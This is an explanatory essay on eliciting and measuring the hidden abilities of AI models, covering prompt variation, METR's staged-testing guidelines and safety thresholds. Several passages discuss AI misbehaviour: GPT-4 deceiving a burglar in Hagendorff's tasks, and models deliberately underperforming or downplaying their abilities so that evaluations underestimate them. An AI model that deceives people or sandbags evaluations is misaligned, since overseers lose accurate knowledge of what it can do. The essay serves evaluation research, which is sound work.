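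Psychologists face the same problem with people and animals. They distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do when tested. A fluent English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make this distinction before concluding from a machine's errors that it lacks an ability.

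Babies seem to expect objects to fall, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their favourite toys, but poor control of their hands could explain that. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to talk. That might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak.

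The babies in the infant experiment were given a new way to respond but no information about gravity, so their responses could only reveal what they already knew. Some of Firestone's other examples are less clear. Image-recognition networks tend to classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object, the networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that they could always have done this but had never needed to. But the training changed the networks, so the result shows only that they could learn to use shape. The same disagreement comes up when evaluators fine-tune a language model to find out what it can do.

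### Ability as success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if, roughly, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of conditions, including a prompt and sampling settings, under which the model reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is attempting the task. The definition doesn't assume that models have intentions.

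An evaluator can check whether a model was attempting the task by changing the question. If it was, its answer should change when the correct answer does and otherwise stay the same. Suppose the evaluator tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If it still answers 57 when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, it wasn't adding the numbers.

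Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples help a model to attempt the right task, while CoT prompts raise its chance of success once it is attempting that task. The tobacco archive case is consistent with the point about attempting the right task, since models that weren't given definitions of the categories were in effect sorting the documents by a slightly different scheme. Harding and Sharadin also favour giving each model the prompt that suits it best when comparing abilities, and they rely on the trying condition to exclude prompts that give the answer away.

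The definition works less well when the prompt explains a method. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved most of the single-stack problems only after seeing a procedure for stacking the blocks. Its plans were for the problems it was given, so it seems to have been trying. The definition allows any prompt, so GPT-4 would count as able to solve any kind of problem it reliably got right. But this shows almost nothing about whether GPT-4 could have worked out a procedure by itself. The simplest remedy is to include the help in the claim. The results support "GPT-4 can build short stacks when shown how" rather than "GPT-4 can plan".

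Evaluators also need alterations whose relevance to the task is clear. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that in translation, for instance, almost any change to the source text could change the correct answer.

### Spoiling the examples and changing the problems

If solved examples help because they demonstrate a method, replacing their reasoning with nonsense should remove most of the gain. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's Codex on the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. For each task, they wrote three examples with sound reasoning and three in which nonsensical steps led to the correct answer. In one of the nonsensical examples, the reasoning went from "tomorrow is 11/12/2019" to "today is 11/12/2018".

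On average, Codex did best with examples whose reasoning was sound, but it did almost as well with nonsensical reasoning, and both beat prompts without reasoning. The researchers also found logical errors in the original examples for at least three of the tasks, and the BIG-Bench Hard team confirmed them.

So most of the average gain didn't depend on correct logic, which suggests that Codex already had much of what it needed. But the spoiled examples still contained useful information. All of them showed the model what kind of steps to write, and one on logical expressions listed the correct order of operations before making an error. The result is also an average for a single early model, and scores varied widely between tasks, so a correct method may have mattered a great deal on some of them.

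If a model does much worse with spoiled examples than with sound ones, the sound examples may have taught it a method, or the spoiled ones may have misled it. Testing examples from an unrelated subject can help to separate these explanations. If they raise the score as much as relevant examples do, the method probably wasn't responsible for the gain.

Evaluators can also try the prompt on problems that don't resemble its examples. The prompt should still help if it reveals a general ability, but a procedure copied from the examples may fail, as GPT-4's often did on taller stacks of blocks. The new problems may also be harder, so the evaluator should run the plain prompt on both sets and compare how much the other prompt improves the score on each.

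Another check is to reword the question to remove a suspected obstacle without adding information about the answer. This comes closest to the experiment with the babies.

### The faux pas test

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo et al., 2024) used all of this reasoning. It gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B a set of psychological tests, 15 times each, and compared them with 250 people. One test was about recognising a faux pas. In one of its stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will buy new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

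GPT-4 did much worse than people, and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, was perfect in all but one run. Judging only by the scores, LLaMA2-70B would seem to understand these situations and GPT-4 would not.

When the GPT models got the question wrong, they nearly always replied that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker knew. The models might have been unable to work out what the speaker knew, or unable to decide which possibility was more likely, or they might just have avoided committing to an answer. The researchers therefore asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. With this wording, GPT-4 answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved, but still missed about 9% of the items.

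But "didn't know" was the right answer every time, so a model that always assumed ignorance would have got full marks. To test for this, Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories in three versions each. The speaker's remark suggested ignorance in one version, suggested knowledge in another, and gave no indication in the third. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction when the remark suggested ignorance or knowledge. When the remark gave no indication, GPT-4 answered that it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 responses. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ significantly between the knowledge version and the version with no indication. Its perfect score may have come from a tendency to assume ignorance.

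A tiered test would have worked well for GPT-4, because the low score would have triggered a retest, and the reworded question would have shown that GPT-4 could make the inference. But the test would not have rechecked LLaMA2-70B, whose high score was more misleading than GPT-4's low one. Checks for false successes therefore have to cover high scores.

The reworded question shows only that GPT-4 could judge which explanation was likelier when asked to. The model didn't give that judgement unprompted, and a user who asks the original question will still get the cautious answer. That answer is also defensible, because the story doesn't specify what Lisa knew.

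### Deceiving someone who expects a trick

The case for a hidden ability is weaker in a study of deception. In one task from *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023), a burglar asks which of two rooms contains a valuable object, and the model must say which room it would point out to prevent the theft. In another, it chooses which of two boxes to label as containing the object. GPT-4 misled the burglar 98.3% of the time in the first task and every time in the second.

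In the harder, "second-order" versions, the model is told that the burglar expects a trick. It should then point to the room that contains the object, because the burglar will go to the other one. Hagendorff ran 240 questions of each type, first with a plain prompt and then with a request to think step by step.

| Model and second-order task | Plain prompt | With CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, choosing a room | 11.7% | 70.0% |
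| GPT-4, labelling a box | 62.1% | 72.9% |
| ChatGPT, choosing a room | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| ChatGPT, labelling a box | 3.3% | 3.8% |

The abstract of the published version, *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), reports 71.46% for GPT-4 with CoT, which is the average of the two tasks. Without CoT the average was 36.9%, and most of the difference comes from the task with the rooms.

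Some evidence suggests that the prompt revealed an ability GPT-4 already had. In a separate test without CoT, Hagendorff asked where a person would look after hearing that someone planned to trick them. GPT-4 answered correctly 95.4% of the time in the version with rooms, so it could make the key inference but rarely acted on it. But ChatGPT got 85.8% of those questions right and gained nothing from CoT, so being able to make the inference was not enough for CoT to help.

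Some of the gain may also have come from the wording of the CoT prompt. The prompt included an instruction to think about everyone's "intentions, beliefs, and knowledge", which is a hint about how to solve the problem. A further run with only "Let's think step by step" would have shown how much the hint contributed.

Confusion could also explain part of the rise. Guessing between the two options on each question would score about 50%, but GPT-4 scored only 11.7% with the plain prompt because it usually gave the answer that suits the simple version. A model that forgot where the object was and guessed would therefore have improved its score, and Hagendorff reports that the models did sometimes lose track of the objects while reasoning. If the guesses split evenly, a score of 70% means that at least 40% of the answers came from something better than guessing.

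*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a later review, cites this research as showing that GPT-4 can carry out deception strategies. The simple tasks support that claim well. It should be qualified for the second-order tasks, where GPT-4 succeeded in about seven cases out of ten with a prompt that told it what to consider. Neither result shows how inclined GPT-4 was to deceive people, since the tasks gave it a reason to mislead a burglar.

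### What a failed retest rules out

A failed retest is evidence only about the prompts the evaluator tried, and the number of attempts limits how strong that evidence is. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by a model's probability of solving a problem within a computing budget, and distinguishes problems the model solves reliably from those where success is practically impossible. A test with few attempts is poor at distinguishing practically impossible successes from rare ones. If a model fails all 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100 attempts would almost certainly include at least one success.

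A single failed item shows even less about latent ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) recommends grouping similar items before diagnosing a weakness, because any one failure can come from unstable output, ambiguous wording or a parsing error.

Failures become more informative as the evaluator removes likely obstacles, as the researchers did with Nim. GPT-4's low score on the ConceptARC puzzles became much better evidence of a weakness once it persisted under a fuller prompt. A report of a failed retest should therefore list the obstacles that the new prompts removed, because knowing that a model failed under four prompts is of little use if all four had the same token limit.

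The prompt itself can keep a model from showing an ability. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play children aged one to six and asked them questions about false beliefs. The models answered more questions correctly as the age of the simulated child rose. Few evaluators would ask a model to play a child, but any persona in a first-pass prompt could limit the answers, and evaluators can easily remove the persona for a retest. A model may also underperform deliberately, and better wording would not necessarily fix that.

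### Fine-tuning, tools and larger budgets

Prompting usually takes fewer resources than other forms of elicitation, but it often achieves less. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training, including prompts, tools, and software that lets a model work through a task in stages. By their estimate, most of the methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The models in that review are now old, and the estimates came from published results instead of new experiments, so the rough size of the effect matters more than the exact figures.

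More recent evidence concerns inference budgets, the amount of computation a model can use while working on a task. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested AI agents on simulated cyber attacks with many steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million tokens and varied only the prompt could have mistaken the effect of the token budget for a limit of the model's ability.

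A gain from a larger budget is fairly easy to interpret, because the evaluator has given the model more room to work and no new information. When the gain comes from tools, the ability belongs to the model and the tools together. A model that multiplies large numbers by running a program has shown that it can write and use the program, which may be all that a user cares about. Conversely, Harding and Sharadin point out that a perfect filter on harmful answers would remove an ability from the product but leave it in the model.

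Fine-tuning results are the hardest to interpret because fine-tuning changes the model. Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model, but add that if very little training is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. The amount of training needed could also be used to measure how deeply the ability was hidden. But training on the tested task can also teach it from scratch, so the evaluator has to report both the content and the amount of the training data.

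### Sorting failures by cause

In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines for a staged test in which evaluators examine why the model failed, rather than selecting tasks by their scores as in a tiered test.

Evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They make sure the model follows instructions, give it suitable tools, let it reason in writing and help it manage long tasks. If several versions of the model or its software exist, they use the one that performs best. They then read the failed runs, first on development tasks and later on separate test tasks, and sort the failures into three groups.

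| Type of failure | Example | What evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it even during the final test, by repairing and rerunning, continuing from that point, or counting the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, but leave it alone in the final test |
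| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or work on it during development and accept what remains |

The trade-off group exists because some fixes help with one task and hurt with another. For example, telling a model to check less would save tokens on one task but cause mistakes on others. Spurious failures should be ones that an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct. They should also recur and err in the same direction, as when a model always assumes a task is easier than it is.

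Counting spurious failures as successes can inflate a score. Suppose that out of 100 runs a model succeeds in 40, refuses in 20, and tries but fails in the other 40. Its plain score is 40%, and counting the refusals as successes raises it to 60%. The model succeeded in half of the 80 runs it attempted, so if it would have done equally well on the 20 it refused, the right figure is 50%. Rerunning those 20 with the refusals removed would show how well it does on them. For a safety test, the 60% figure at least errs on the side of caution.

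METR also included checks for scores that overstate a model's ability. A model may succeed on very hard tasks through a lucky guess or because it memorised a solution. A much better score on the development tasks than on the final ones suggests that the evaluators tuned too closely to the development tasks.

The guidelines describe their recommendations as somewhat informed guesses. They had not yet been used in a full evaluation, and they offer no experimental evidence that the three types of failure are natural groups or would respond to fixes as expected. The boundary between spurious and real failures is especially open to dispute, because an evaluator may not know how easy a problem is to fix until someone has tried.

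### When staging suits a safety decision

Safety evaluations often inform decisions that depend on a threshold. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, describes thresholds that call for specific action once a risk crosses them. For example, a developer may have to add safeguards if its model turns out to give substantial help with cyber attacks.

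Staged testing suits decisions that depend on a threshold, because further elicitation can change the decision only when the first score falls short. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model can complete more than 20% of a set of 200 dangerous tasks. If the model completes 35% with a plain prompt, the developer must add them, since a lower score with another prompt would not show that the model lacks the ability. If it completes 8%, a better prompt might still raise the score above 20%, so the developer needs to try stronger elicitation. The distortions that make merged scores unsuitable for ranking models matter much less here, because the developer is comparing one model with a fixed threshold.

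The high score still has to be genuine. Evaluators would need to repeat a result of 22%, which has a standard error of about three points, especially if it came from the best of several prompts. They should also check for memorised answers and for tasks that a model can pass without the dangerous skill. An average can also hide danger. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful abilities, any success may be a concern, so evaluators may need to count the tasks the model solves at least once in many attempts.

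A score just below a threshold deserves more elicitation effort than one far below it, because a modest improvement would change the decision. Re-testing only the weak tasks and the UK institute's practice of putting more work into elicitation when early results look strong therefore both direct effort to where it could change the decision, although they seem to conflict. This holds only if evaluators first check very low scores for spurious failures.

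No number of failed prompts proves that a model lacks an ability, so it is hard to know when to stop testing a model that scores low. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model, and to at least matching what realistic malicious users could achieve. Beyond prompting, the listed methods include fine-tuning, tools and larger inference budgets. For a model that scored low, a plain prompt followed by a few worked examples would not meet this standard.

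According to a Redwood Research analysis of elicitation, before evaluators treat a score as an upper limit on misuse risk, they must show that their testers are at least as skilled and well resourced as the attackers they stand in for. They must also repeat the test when better elicitation methods become public, because the limit applies only to the methods available at the time of the test.

If evaluators worry that the model itself will do better in use than it did in the test, they can fine-tune it to perform as well as possible. The resulting score is an upper limit only if any underperformance on the test tasks also appears on the training tasks, and the training both penalises and removes it. Each of these conditions can fail. Human graders may not recognise the best possible answer, and human demonstrations may teach a worse strategy than the model's own. On one research engineering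 benchmark, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to work like people might have held them back.

Choosing the training tasks is also difficult. If they are too close to the test tasks, training may teach the model the skill the evaluators are trying to measure. If they are too different, the model may improve on them and still underperform on the test.
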